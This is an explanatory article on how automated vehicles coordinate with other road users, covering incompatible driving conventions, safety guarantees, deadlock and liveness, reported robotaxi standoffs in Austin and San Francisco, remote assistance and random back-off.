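# Automated vehicles among road users who follow different rules or behave adversarially: coordination, failure and safety guarantees

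## How an automated vehicle shares the road

An automated vehicle is one whose software does all the driving within a permitted area and set of conditions. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, which passengers hail by phone. Robotaxis are already a common sight in San Francisco, Beijing and Abu Dhabi, according to The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026). In September 2026, fifteen cars running software from the British company Wayve, each with a safety driver aboard, began carrying passengers in London. Waymo, which started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, reports more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

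Much of driving consists of seeing well and steering accurately. It gets harder when two road users (drivers, pedestrians, cyclists or automated vehicles) need the same few metres of road, and often no light or sign settles who goes first. People work this out by habit, by glancing at each other or by braking slightly. An automated vehicle has to do it without knowing what the other driver is thinking or how another company's car is programmed.

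### One planning cycle at a junction without signals

Engineers usually describe the software's work as a loop. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides it into sensing (building a picture of the surroundings), planning (deciding what to do) and acting (passing the decision to the steering, motor and brakes). Prediction comes between sensing and planning, because a plan must account for how the scene will change. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one part of the system combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and another predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the vehicle. A separate layer then checks each path against physical limits and traffic law. The loop repeats several times a second.

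Suppose the ego vehicle, the one whose decisions are being analysed, has stopped at the edge of a small crossroads with no lights or signs. It needs about 3.5 seconds to get across. Another car is coming from the left at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). It is 30 metres from the point where the two paths cross and will reach that point in three seconds. Under the rules in the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, the ego vehicle may go because it arrived first.

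Sensing supplies the other car's position and speed, and prediction must then estimate whether the driver will yield or carry on. A comfortable stop, braking at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 17 metres from that speed, so a driver who intends to yield may not brake for another 1.3 seconds. Until then, that driver looks exactly like one who has not noticed the junction, and a better sensor would not remove the ambiguity. The planner can send the ego vehicle across at once, relying on the other driver to brake, wait for the braking to start, or creep forward and see how the driver responds. The brakes or motor carry out the choice, the other driver reacts, and the next cycle begins from a scene that the ego vehicle has changed.

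The same handbook warns drivers never to assume that others will give way. Nobody could follow this literally, because even a driver who waits is assuming that the other car is not also waiting. A planner can choose its assumptions with care, as people do without thinking. They follow the car in front without preparing for the hardest stop physically possible, and they drive past a pedestrian on the pavement without allowing for the pedestrian to leap into the road. Both examples come from a presentation by the engineers' association IEEE (2022) of its standard 2846, which lists the minimum that developers must take into account about other road users. The standard covers behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. For a junction like this one, developers must set bounds on how hard the other car brakes, how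 sharply it turns and how long its driver takes to respond, and must account for people who violate their right of way or give it up.

It is difficult to decide what limits an automated vehicle should assume for other road users' movements. German regulation lets the vehicle assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 10 metres per second squared. For pedestrians, the speeds in the literature that IEEE reviewed range from an average of about 1.5 metres per second on a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 for someone running across the road, which is roughly the peak speed of the fastest sprinters. A vehicle that allowed for that maximum at every kerb would make very little progress.

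### Rules for who goes first

A coordination protocol is the rule a road user uses to decide who goes first, who moves where and what signals mean. It may come from legislation, a programmer's code, or what a driver or learning program has picked up through practice.

The four-way stop, a North American junction with a stop sign on every approach, has a simple protocol. The first vehicle to arrive goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the left yields to the one on the right. Yielding to the right is a convention, meaning a protocol that works because others follow it too, and yielding to the left would work just as well if everyone did it. The rule fails when four cars arrive at once, because each has a car on its right and should wait for it. Section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code, in the *2024 California Code*, settles ties between two vehicles. When the Tulsa television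 station KJRH asked experts about ties between four, they had no good rule of thumb and suggested letting the more aggressive driver go first. That works as long as the drivers aren't all equally aggressive.

Merging also has a written rule, which requires the entering driver to yield to traffic already in the lane. In dense traffic, following it strictly would leave people at the end of the ramp for a long time, so in practice merging is closer to a negotiation. According to Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, the merging vehicle has to estimate, before the ramp ends, how willing a particular driver is to make room.

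On a steep road too narrow for two cars, the California handbook gives priority to the one going uphill, since the driver facing downhill has more control when reversing. On a level street narrowed by parked cars on both sides, many places have no rule. Strelau, Imbsweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation Behavior of Drivers at Inner City Deadlock-Situations*, studied a street like this in Karlsruhe, where German law gives neither side priority. Drivers worked out who went first mostly by how they moved, and headlight flashes were the most common explicit signal. The researchers then had 22 volunteers on a training ground meet an oncoming car whose driver followed a script. When the oncoming car slowed to 15 km/h and flashed its lights, the probability that the volunteer drove through first was 83%. When it slowed to the same speed and kept rolling without a flash, the probability was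 9%. The sample was small and almost entirely young men, but the difference is large, and it comes from the flash and what the car did after slowing. Software that considered only the drop in speed would make the same prediction in both cases and be badly wrong in one of them.

### Three sources of trouble

Some encounters go wrong because a road user mistakenly breaks a rule it normally follows. For example, someone at a four-way stop may lose track of whose turn it is. Automated vehicles make such mistakes too. In November 2026, a Waymo in Austin turned into the wrong lane and left a Tesla robotaxi stuck between two Waymos (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*).

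Other encounters go wrong even though nobody has made a mistake, because the two sides follow protocols that are each sound but don't match. For example, one driver may have learned that flashing headlights mean "after you", and another that they mean "I'm coming through". Each has driven safely for years among people who use the signal as they do. If they meet at opposite ends of a narrow street and the second driver flashes, both will drive forward.

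Some people interfere on purpose. A pedestrian who has worked out that robotaxis always stop can step in front of one to save ten seconds, or to annoy the passengers. In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) study how two vehicles can settle on compatible moves without radio contact. They set such behaviour aside as rare in traffic because each vehicle is trying to get somewhere, not to attack anyone. That seems right for most drivers most of the time, but it is a premise of their method, and they give no count of incidents to support it.

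Honest mistakes, mismatched protocols and deliberate interference need different remedies. Extra distance and early braking absorb most honest mistakes, and the person who made one usually tries to correct it. Caution helps much less with mismatched protocols, since two cautious vehicles can each stop for the other and stay there. But a mismatch is consistent, so a vehicle that works out the other's rule can adapt to it. A road user who interferes deliberately adjusts to whatever the ego vehicle does, and can exploit a fixed habit of giving way that is a virtue with everyone else.

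A car that enters a junction out of turn may have a distracted driver, a driver from a place with a different custom, or a bully at the wheel. These can look identical from the outside, and the automated vehicle has to respond within a second or so, before it could find out which it is facing. The cause can be hard to identify even afterwards. The Irish Times carried a London cab driver's account of a traffic jam he ran into near Tower Bridge, where two automated vehicles had met head-on in a one-lane road and neither could get out until the safety drivers took over. One car's software could have been faulty, or both cars could have been running reasonable software that made each wait for the other.

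### Why protocols differ

Traffic law specifies less than most drivers suppose. Doug Dahl of the Washington Traffic Safety Commission writes in the Kitsap Daily News column *Make sure to have plenty of patience at 4-way stops* (2025) that "first to arrive, first to go" appears in his state's driver guide but not in the statute. The statute requires a driver who has stopped to yield to any vehicle in the intersection or close enough to be an "immediate hazard". Maryland law, according to the Harford County Sheriff's Office page *Four Way Stops*, gives nobody the right of way at a four-way stop and only specifies to whom each driver must yield. Drivers in both states take turns and rarely notice the difference between this custom and the law. But a programmer has to turn "immediate hazard" into a number, and two careful companies can choose different ones.

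Local custom fills gaps in the written rules, and it varies from place to place. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) includes the meaning of a headlight flash among its examples of local driving culture. Experts who contributed to *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) wanted automated vehicles to recognise regional habits of yielding, but one made an exception for customs that break the law, such as ignoring the rules at roundabouts. A vehicle that follows this advice will sometimes be the only one at a roundabout obeying the written rule, which the drivers around it won't expect.

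Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) contrasts Waymo, which combines several kinds of sensor with detailed maps and separate safety checks, with Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, which are building "end-to-end" systems, single neural networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. What a network does on a narrow street depends on the driving it learned from and on what its training rewarded. Waymo first relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, and now has far more mileage from its own vehicles, which it supplements with trial and error in simulation. Engineers may never have written down when such a car yields, so there may be no rule to publish even if the company were willing. According to *MIND-CAVs* (2026), production systems do not negotiate explicitly with other vehicles, but infer what they can from motion. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger,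 2026) describes a three-way standoff between a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla, which pedestrians filmed.

### What a safety guarantee is

A safety guarantee is a proved statement that a specified kind of collision cannot happen, or happens less often than a stated rate, if listed assumptions hold. For example, the ego vehicle at the crossroads is guaranteed not to collide with the nearest car on the side road if no car there exceeds 15 metres per second, the sensors have correctly located the nearest one 60 metres away, and the ego vehicle clears the junction within 3.5 seconds. In that time the other car covers at most 15 × 3.5 = 52.5 metres, so it cannot reach the crossing point, whatever its driver intends.

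The proof is valid, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second would still cover 70 metres and hit the ego vehicle, because one of the proof's assumptions is false. It is therefore useful to ask how often a guarantee's assumptions are false on real roads. The standard example is the safe following distance behind another car, which depends on the braking one assumes. Guarantees also rest on assumptions about sensing. IEEE 2846 does not cover perception errors, and its working group states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

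An automated vehicle has to make some assumptions about how other people will behave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that is surrounded by traffic and can do nothing to stop a neighbouring car from steering into it. They conclude that nobody can promise an automated vehicle will never be in a collision, and aim instead for one that never causes a collision and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

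They want proofs because demonstrating safety by road testing would take too much driving. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours. By their estimate, confirming that a vehicle is a thousand times safer would take on the order of 30 billion miles of testing, and in principle any change to the planning software would restart the count. They chose the thousandfold target themselves, inspired partly by aviation. Confirming that a vehicle matches human drivers would take something like 30 million miles, which Waymo passed long ago, although it kept changing the software along the way.

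### What a closed-loop simulation is

Developers do much of their testing on computers because nobody can stage every dangerous encounter on a public road. The simplest method, called open-loop simulation, replays a recording of real traffic and lets the software drive through it. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the automated vehicle. This makes the test invalid at a junction. A recorded driver who crossed because the junction was empty that day will cross in the replay even if the automated vehicle is in the way, and will pass straight through it.

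In a closed-loop simulation, the other road users respond to the ego vehicle. At each small step of simulated time, every vehicle observes the scene and chooses an action, the simulator moves them all, and the new scene becomes the input for the next step. If the ego vehicle creeps forward, a car approaching from the left may brake, or speed up to get through first, and the ego vehicle must then respond. Waymo trains and tests its software this way, and runs tens of billions of simulated miles.

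The weak point of testing in simulation is the simulated drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that proving a simulator faithful is as hard as proving the driving software safe. A simulator might predict one program's accident rate perfectly, they wrote, and still be wrong about a new version that, once in a hundred million times, does something odd that confuses human drivers, because nobody had modelled how people would react. This is still a good reason to distrust absolute accident rates from a simulator. It matters less when the aim is to find failures, since engineers can judge whether a simulated crash is realistic. Simulated drivers also yield, flash their lights and push in according to a protocol that their makers chose or a program learned, so a vehicle that does well among them has shown only that it can share the road with drivers of that kind.

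## When two coordination protocols are incompatible

Two cars approach each other on an unmarked lane that is just wide enough for both. They pass if both drivers steer to their own right or both steer to their own left. If one steers right and the other left, both cars end up on the same side of the lane, facing each other. In the table, a meeting scores 1 if the cars get past and 0 if they don't.

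| | Other car moves to its right | Other car moves to its left |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle moves to its right | 1 | 0 |
| Ego vehicle moves to its left | 0 | 1 |

The philosopher David Lewis used almost the same example in a 1969 book on convention. In the passage, reproduced in *David Lewis On Convention* (1975), drivers on a winding two-lane road hardly care which lane they use as long as the others use it too. Lewis's account is arguably still the standard one in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), and a central claim is that conventions sustain themselves. Suppose a share p of drivers keeps right and the rest keep left. A car that keeps right gets past a share p of the cars it meets, so keeping right is the better habit whenever p is above one half, and a small majority tends to grow. A driver who guesses which side the other will take fails half the time.

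*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) defines compatibility for any pair of programs. Each program has a policy, a rule for choosing an action from what it has observed, and J(A, B) is the score that policies A and B earn together. The policies are compatible if J(A, B) is high and incompatible if it is low. For traffic, it helps to add that incompatible policies must have high J(A, A) and J(B, B), since otherwise a low J(A, B) may only mean that one of the policies is poor. If A is "keep right" and B is "keep left", J(A, A) and J(B, B) are 1 and J(A, B) is 0. An inspection of either car alone would find nothing wrong. A program that can adapt may be compatible with both, which is why Sriraman and colleagues let one policy belong to several conventions.

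Careful driving does not solve the problem for either car. Qi and colleagues call an action robust if it leads to an acceptable outcome whatever sensible action the other party takes. In the left-right game neither driver has a robust action, because either choice fails if the other driver makes the opposite one. Real drivers can also brake, which may prevent a crash, but if both cars stop facing each other, neither gets past.

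### Broken rules and conflicting interests

A driver who drifts over the centre line while reading a text message has broken a rule they accept, and returning to the lane fixes the problem. When two drivers follow incompatible rules, however, following them more reliably makes the encounter more likely to fail. Suppose one car keeps right 90% of the time, the other keeps left 90% of the time, and each does the reverse otherwise. They get past each other only when exactly one of them deviates, which happens in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of meetings. If both follow their rules 99% of the time, the figure falls to about 2%.

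The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's definition, under which everyone in a population conforms to some regularity, expects everyone else to conform, has roughly the same preferences as the others, and wants to conform if nearly everyone else does. There must also be an alternative regularity that would have served if nearly everyone had followed it instead. Two populations can each meet these conditions among their own members while following different regularities. When a member of one meets a member of the other, each wrongly expects the other to follow their own population's regularity.

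The condition about preferences matters too, because two drivers who meet on a street with room for one car both want to get through, but each would rather go first. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call failures between agents with the same goal "miscoordination" and failures between agents with different goals "conflict". They treat two automated vehicles on one road as close to miscoordination, because a collision would harm both far more than getting slightly ahead would benefit either. That is reasonable for avoiding a crash, but less so for deciding who waits, because there the drivers' preferences differ.

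In a simple example where drivers' interests partly conflict, a shared rule more than doubles their average score. Each driver gets 2 points for going first, 1 for going second, and nothing if both go or both wait. (The encyclopedia uses the same numbers for two people whose phone call has dropped, each hoping the other will pay to ring back.) Without a shared rule, the drivers can only randomise, and the only probability of going that both can use without either wanting to change is 2/3. Both then go in 4/9 of meetings and both wait in 1/9, so five meetings in nine fail and each driver averages 2/3 of a point. If both obeyed the same coin toss, no meeting would fail and each would average 1.5. A traffic light or a rule that the uphill car goes first serves the same purpose as the coin. In real traffic a crash is much worse than a standoff, so drivers are more timid than these numbers imply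 and some of the crashes become standoffs.

The remedy depends on whether the parties' interests coincide. If they do, nobody has a reason to lie, and Hammond and colleagues point out that one agent can announce its move and the rest can follow. Two companies whose cars swerved to opposite sides could fix the problem simply by agreeing on a convention. If interests conflict, a driver who wants to go first may bluff, and a company may prefer a protocol that gets its own passengers through sooner.

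### How protocols differ

Which side of the road to drive on is the most obvious difference between protocols, but the least likely to cause trouble on an ordinary road, because every country has a rule for it. It can still matter where lane markings end, as in a car park aisle, or where drivers have to clear a path for an ambulance.

Priority rules are harder, because two of them can agree in most encounters and clash in the rest. Suppose two cars meet at a small crossroads, where one car's program gives priority to the first to arrive and the other's gives priority to the car on the right. If the car on the right arrives first, the programs agree. If the car on the left arrives first, both cars go when the left-hand car follows arrival order and the right-hand car follows position, and both wait when the programs are swapped. If arrival order and the assignment of programs to cars are random,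 the programs agree in half the meetings, a quarter risk a collision and a quarter end in a standoff. A developer who saw only a handful of these meetings might well conclude that the programs are compatible.

Drivers also differ in the size of gap they accept. In a Californian study of 1,573 left turns across oncoming traffic, the median accepted gap was 6 seconds, the 15th percentile 4.1 and the 80th 8.6. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) cites these figures and uses a 5-second gap for its simulated vehicle, because the vehicle hit oncoming cars when the gap was shorter. The people who took 4-second gaps presumably turned faster or counted on the oncoming driver to slow down, but a driver used to a place where nobody turns across such a short gap will not slow down for them.

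Following distance varies even more. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 120 simulated or staged runs in which Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, followed another vehicle. It never hit the vehicle ahead, but its median minimum headway (the time it would take to reach the car in front) was 8.51 seconds, while the upper limit for normal driving is 2.2 seconds. At 10 metres per second, that is a gap of 85 metres instead of 22. A lane full of such cars would safely carry about 420 vehicles an hour. If one of them drives among ordinary drivers, they will keep moving into the gap and the car will keep dropping back to restore it, so coordination partly fails even though nobody crashes.

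A single company's cars need not share a single protocol. Axios' *Your Tesla could drive like a jerk* (2022) describes a driver-assistance release that let owners pick "Chill", "Average" or "Assertive". In Assertive mode, cars followed others more closely and rolled through stop signs. A later profile, Mad Max, is faster and changes lanes more often than the one called Hurry, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. A person remains responsible for driving in all of these modes.

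Signals cause trouble when the same light or gesture has two established meanings. On Mexican highways, a lorry driver may switch on the left indicator to tell the car behind that it is safe to overtake. Elsewhere that light means the lorry is about to turn left. A driver used to the Mexican meaning may therefore try to overtake a lorry that is turning across their path.

Radio messages could remove that sort of ambiguity, but only if both vehicles interpret them in the same way. Suppose one company's cars broadcast when they will enter a junction, and another company's software reads this as when they will have cleared it. Cars from the same company would coordinate correctly, but a car from the second company would set off just as a car from the first drove in. Qi and colleagues list "protocol ambiguity" among the weaknesses of coordination by radio, particularly between vehicles of different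 designs. Hammond and colleagues note more generally that agents have to connect messages to actions in the same way.

### The American and Indian ambulance experiment

Hammond and colleagues tested incompatible conventions by fine-tuning (further training) two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on different driving rules. One copy learned American rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle through. The other learned Indian rules, under which they move left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, which were questions and answers about emergency lanes, yielding and other manoeuvres, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

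In each simulation, an ambulance came up from behind on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision, a model that accepts images, described the scene in words to both fine-tuned models. Each then chose from a set of simple moves, such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed". The researchers counted a failure whenever conflicting moves blocked the ambulance. The American and Indian models failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%). Two GPT-3.5 models without fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40 (5%).

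Chance would not produce a difference that large, but the cause is less certain. The untuned pair were copies of one model, so they shared any habits they had, and Hammond and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the report that systems derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another. The pair's low failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how two unrelated untuned models would have done. The researchers also report no runs that paired two American models or two Indian models, which are the J(A, A) and J(B, B) of the definition. Without those runs, the report cannot rule out that some of the 31 failures came from fine-tuning that made the models worse drivers in general. Incompatibility is still the likelier explanation, because the researchers say the models often disagreed about which side to take.

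The set-up also made disagreement unusually harmful. Each car picked one discrete move, whereas a real driver who starts to pull left and sees the next car pulling right has a second or two to change course, though they may use it badly. The road had only two lanes, so one car in each filled it. A third lane or a hard shoulder would have left some room. Drivers can also coordinate by making opposite moves. On German motorways, drivers in the left-hand lane move left and everyone else moves right, which opens a corridor between them. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is simple and that its results may not carry over to complex sensors or continuous control.

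GPT-3.5 was already old when the report appeared in February 2025, and by late 2026 it is several generations behind. A stronger model would probably ask which country it was in, which would solve this problem because the side on which to make way depends on the place. Knowing the country would not help with differences that the place does not settle, such as how long a gap to accept, because even a very capable driver cannot deduce someone else's arbitrary choice.

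### How often different fleets would meet

Suppose three companies run all the automated vehicles in a city, with shares of 40%, 40% and 20%, and that these vehicles meet each other at random. The chance that two vehicles that meet belong to the same company is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36, so 64% of these meetings are between vehicles from different fleets. In general, this fraction is one minus the sum of the squared shares.

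A developer that tests its software only against copies of itself has therefore covered about a third of the meetings. Cross-play, in which developers test separately trained programs with one another, would cover the rest. The smallest fleet has a reason to copy another company's protocol, because 80% of its meetings involve another company's car, against 60% for each of the larger fleets. If it adopted the protocol of one of the larger fleets, the share of all meetings that pair different protocols would fall to 48%. If the two large fleets agreed on a protocol instead, the share would fall to 32%. Different settings within a fleet would raise the share, to 72% if one of the large fleets split evenly between two driving profiles.

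None of these percentages is a failure rate. In most meetings the cars don't compete for space, and two companies may well have chosen compatible rules. *Understanding Heterogeneity of Automated Vehicles and Its Traffic-level Impact* (2024) found that adaptive cruise control systems from different makers follow other cars differently, but that they differ less from one another than from human drivers. The percentages also assume that cars meet at random, whereas fleets cluster in particular cities and districts. Automated vehicles are still a small part of traffic in most places. If they made up 2% of the vehicles in the city, 0.04% of all meetings would involve two of them, and about one meeting in 4,000 would pair different fleets.

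The number of companies is growing, though. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,400 automated test vehicles from over 80 manufacturers in the United States. It also gives a reason not to assume that the 36% of meetings within a fleet are safe. In its opening example, an automated vehicle avoids a scripted car. When a second automated vehicle replaces the scripted car, with the same starting points and destinations, the two collide because each keeps adjusting to the other. Both vehicles in such a test run the same driving system, so this is not a clash between companies' protocols. Tests that mix driving systems have begun to appear, including one in *CoSafe* (2026), where the vehicles also share data by V2X.

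For now, nearly all the road users that automated vehicles meet are people, and people's protocols change. According to *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), a growing body of research reports that people drive differently around automated vehicles. The paper examines whether drivers exploit these vehicles' predictable caution by cutting in closer ahead of them than they would ahead of an equally attentive person. Simulations are poorly suited to predicting such changes. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) found that most current methods either make every vehicle behave like a human driver or ignore how humans adapt to automated ones.

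### Whether traffic law removes the problem

Traffic law settles which side of the road to use, along with many disputes about priority. Nobody in California has to guess which side an oncoming car will take, because the law sets it for everyone, and no company would deploy a car that drove on the other side. The ambulance experiment required one driver to follow the wrong country's rules, but a company that moves into a new country will change its software to follow the local ones.

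But much of traffic law only rules out some moves and doesn't choose among the rest. Qi and colleagues describe two vehicles that meet in a narrow corridor with a waiting bay. Either vehicle can pull into the bay while the other drives through. Both solutions are acceptable, but the vehicles need to pick the same one. The law would have to rule out one solution to settle the matter, and on many streets it doesn't, including the narrow one in Karlsruhe where neither side had priority. The law also usually doesn't give a number for an acceptable gap, as with Washington State's "immediate hazard".

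People may also follow a different rule from the written one. At many Indian junctions without signals, drivers routinely ignore legal priority and push into whatever gap they can find. Qi and colleagues note that fixed priority rules fail whenever the other party does not share them, and this applies to legal rules too.

Legislators could fill more of the gaps, as California did with its rule for steep narrow roads. A tie-breaker can be simple or even unfair, as long as both vehicles can apply it and get the same answer. "Uphill goes first" works on a steep road but not where the slope is barely perceptible. "First to arrive" works when the cars arrive two seconds apart, but if they arrive a fifth of a second apart, each car's sensors may show that it was first.

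So the law confines incompatible protocols to encounters where it has no rule, is vague or is widely ignored. Many of those happen at low speed, in car parks, on narrow streets and at four-way stops, where a mismatch is more likely to cause delays than deaths. Merging onto a fast road is a worrying exception, because drivers negotiate there regardless of what the law says. Vehicles that follow the same law and run the same software can still fail to coordinate. Qi and colleagues cite reports of several automated vehicles from one company blocking each other at narrow junctions without signals and in car parks. With identical software and matching views of the scene, each could only make the same choice as the car in front of it.

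## Deadlock, and rules that guarantee progress

The vehicles from one company that blocked one another at narrow junctions did not collide, because each saw the others and stopped in time. Anyone who counted only collisions would call those encounters a success, although the passengers probably would not, since they were held up.

Computer scientists distinguish safety, which means that something bad never happens (here, a collision), from liveness, which means that something good eventually happens (here, every vehicle makes progress). Safety without liveness is easy to achieve. Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues point out in *Rules of the Road* (2020) that cars that all stopped for ever would be perfectly safe.

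A recording of a single collision disproves safety, but no recording can strictly disprove liveness, because the stuck cars might move a second after it ends. For the same reason, a proof that a car will "eventually" cross a junction doesn't rule out an hour's wait, so passengers also need a guaranteed deadline.

Careful cars can block one another in a cycle of waiting. Suppose car A drives east along a street with room for one car and meets car B coming west, with car C close behind B. A waits for B to back out, but B cannot back out until C does. C waits for B to drive on, which B cannot do until A backs out. Each car follows the same reasonable rule of not moving into an occupied space and not reversing while the car in front might still clear the way.

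Computer programs can block one another in the same way, and textbooks list four conditions that must all hold for this to happen: only one party can use a resource at a time, each party keeps what it has while waiting for more, nobody can take it away, and the waiting forms a closed loop. On a street the resource is road space, which two cars can never share. The other three conditions can be broken, because a car can give up its space by reversing, an outsider can move a car, and a traffic rule can stop the loop from closing.

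### Standoffs in Austin

In late October 2026, a video from Austin showed three robotaxis, a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and an Amazon-owned Zoox, stuck on a street with parked cars on both sides. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), which a technology news account uploaded to the Chinese portal ifeng. The Waymo and the Zoox had met head-on. According to the person filming, the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way and moved back and forth several times but failed to clear the street. Herger, whose blog post embeds the video, writes that "duels" between two robotaxis had happened before.

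If the person filming described it correctly, the Cybercab kept acting without getting anywhere, which blocks a street just as much as waiting does. Computer scientists call this livelock, and it also happens when two people in a corridor keep stepping aside in the same direction.

Neither account quotes any of the companies or reports how long the standoff lasted or how it ended. The Chinese article attributes it to different companies' software having no way to negotiate. That is plausible, but a video taken from the pavement cannot establish it. The Waymo may have misjudged the width of the gap, or a remote employee may have told it to move.

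The account of the November standoff, in which a Waymo's wrong turn left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos, is based on photos and posts that the Cybercab's passenger, Chase Dowling, put on X on November 3. Alvarez's article includes no statement from Waymo or Tesla.

The wrong turn explains how the cars met, but not why they stayed stuck. The Cybercab was between two Waymos, so it could not leave until one of them reversed. The Waymos belonged to the same fleet, and one employee with access to both cars' cameras would have had enough information to choose which should move.

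Such meetings will become more common if the fleets keep growing. The Chinese article puts Waymo's Austin fleet at about 250 cars, and Alvarez reports that the number of vehicles registered to Tesla's service across Texas passed 1,000 in late October. If every fleet in a city doubles and the cars still meet at random, the number of meetings between robotaxis roughly quadruples.

Several earlier standoffs involved only one company. In 2023, about 20 robotaxis from Cruise, a now-closed General Motors unit, jammed San Gabriel Street in Austin. According to InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Causes Gridlock On Austin Street*, the cars crept along with their hazard lights on, and some had turned around and were facing each other. A company spokesperson cited heavy pedestrian and vehicle traffic.

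In December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, reports that one car facing uphill had lightly hit another as it apparently pulled out of a driveway, and that a third was stuck behind them. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* says only that the two cars' front ends appeared to touch. It also reports that residents could not get out of their driveways. Waymo called the incident a learning opportunity. An expert Zhou interviewed blamed the standoff on each vehicle acting independently to keep itself safe, which causes confusion at close quarters. That explanation fits the three-car cycle above, but if the cars did touch, safety failed as well.

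### How people clear a blocked street

When a robotaxi cannot find a way forward, it can request help from a person. At Waymo, remote staff view the scene through the car's cameras and answer a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggest a path. The car's software still does the driving and can reject a suggestion it classifies as unsafe. In a standoff, the person helps mainly by making an arbitrary choice, since it hardly matters which car backs up as long as exactly one does.

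That works best when one company controls every car involved. If a Waymo faces a Zoox, each company's staff can instruct only their own car and must guess what the other company's staff will do. Both may tell their cars to back up, and then both may tell them to go. The staff then face the same coordination problem as the software, but act more slowly. A telephone call between the companies would solve this, but the reports of the Austin standoffs don't mention one.

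Remote staff can also have too much to do at once. According to Cruise's account in Electrek, the company could not reroute its cars by hand quickly enough during the 2023 jam, but it eventually stepped in and the cars drove away by themselves. Deadlocks tend to overload remote staff because one blocked street stops every car that arrives after it. In May 2026, a driver stuck behind two stationary Waymos at a traffic light filmed ten green phases and then called 911. The wait lasted 50 minutes, according to Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move*.

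If remote help fails, somebody has to go to the car. Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* reports that the standoff in San Francisco ended only after a Waymo employee arrived. InsideEVs adds that someone who appeared to be a technician got into one car and moved it to make room for the others.

In the best-documented case, on March 1, 2026, a Waymo on its way to collect a passenger blocked not another robotaxi but an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. The evidence again starts with a bystander's video, but Waymo and the emergency service both confirmed what it shows, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). In CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, a police officer appears to talk to the company through the car's external speaker, then gets in and drives it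 away. Waymo says the car immediately began a U-turn to clear the road and that the officer assisted. Clearing the road took at least a minute.

An officer could not have done this with a Cybercab, which Tesla was advertising as having no steering wheel or pedals when The Texas Tribune (2026) reported its launch in September. The Zoox doesn't have them either. If the company's staff cannot get such a car moving, someone has to tow it or bring equipment to move it. Austin trains its police and ambulance crews to deal with stuck automated vehicles, but a 2017 state law bars Texas cities from regulating them (The Texas Tribune, 2026), so the city can't set its own rule for which robotaxi backs up.

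Remote assistance also raises a security question. Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026) reports Senator Ed Markey's objection that some remote operators work overseas, where hostile actors might more easily take over their workplace and gain something close to control of the cars. The risk depends on what the operators can make a car do. An attacker who could only suggest paths for the software to check could block streets, but would find it much harder to cause a crash.

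### Random back-off

Two cars can also break a standoff without outside help, by choosing at random. Suppose they face each other on a narrow street, both stationary. In each round, each car independently either yields by backing up or goes by creeping forward slowly enough to stop. The ego vehicle yields with probability p and the other car with probability q. The round resolves the standoff if exactly one of them yields, which has probability

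p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

| Ego vehicle yields | Other car yields | Round resolves | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 5.6 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | no end |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 2 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 2 |

Two cars that meet on a narrow road will deadlock if both always yield or if neither ever does. Progress is guaranteed only if one yields and the other goes, and a convention such as "uphill goes first" decides which does which.

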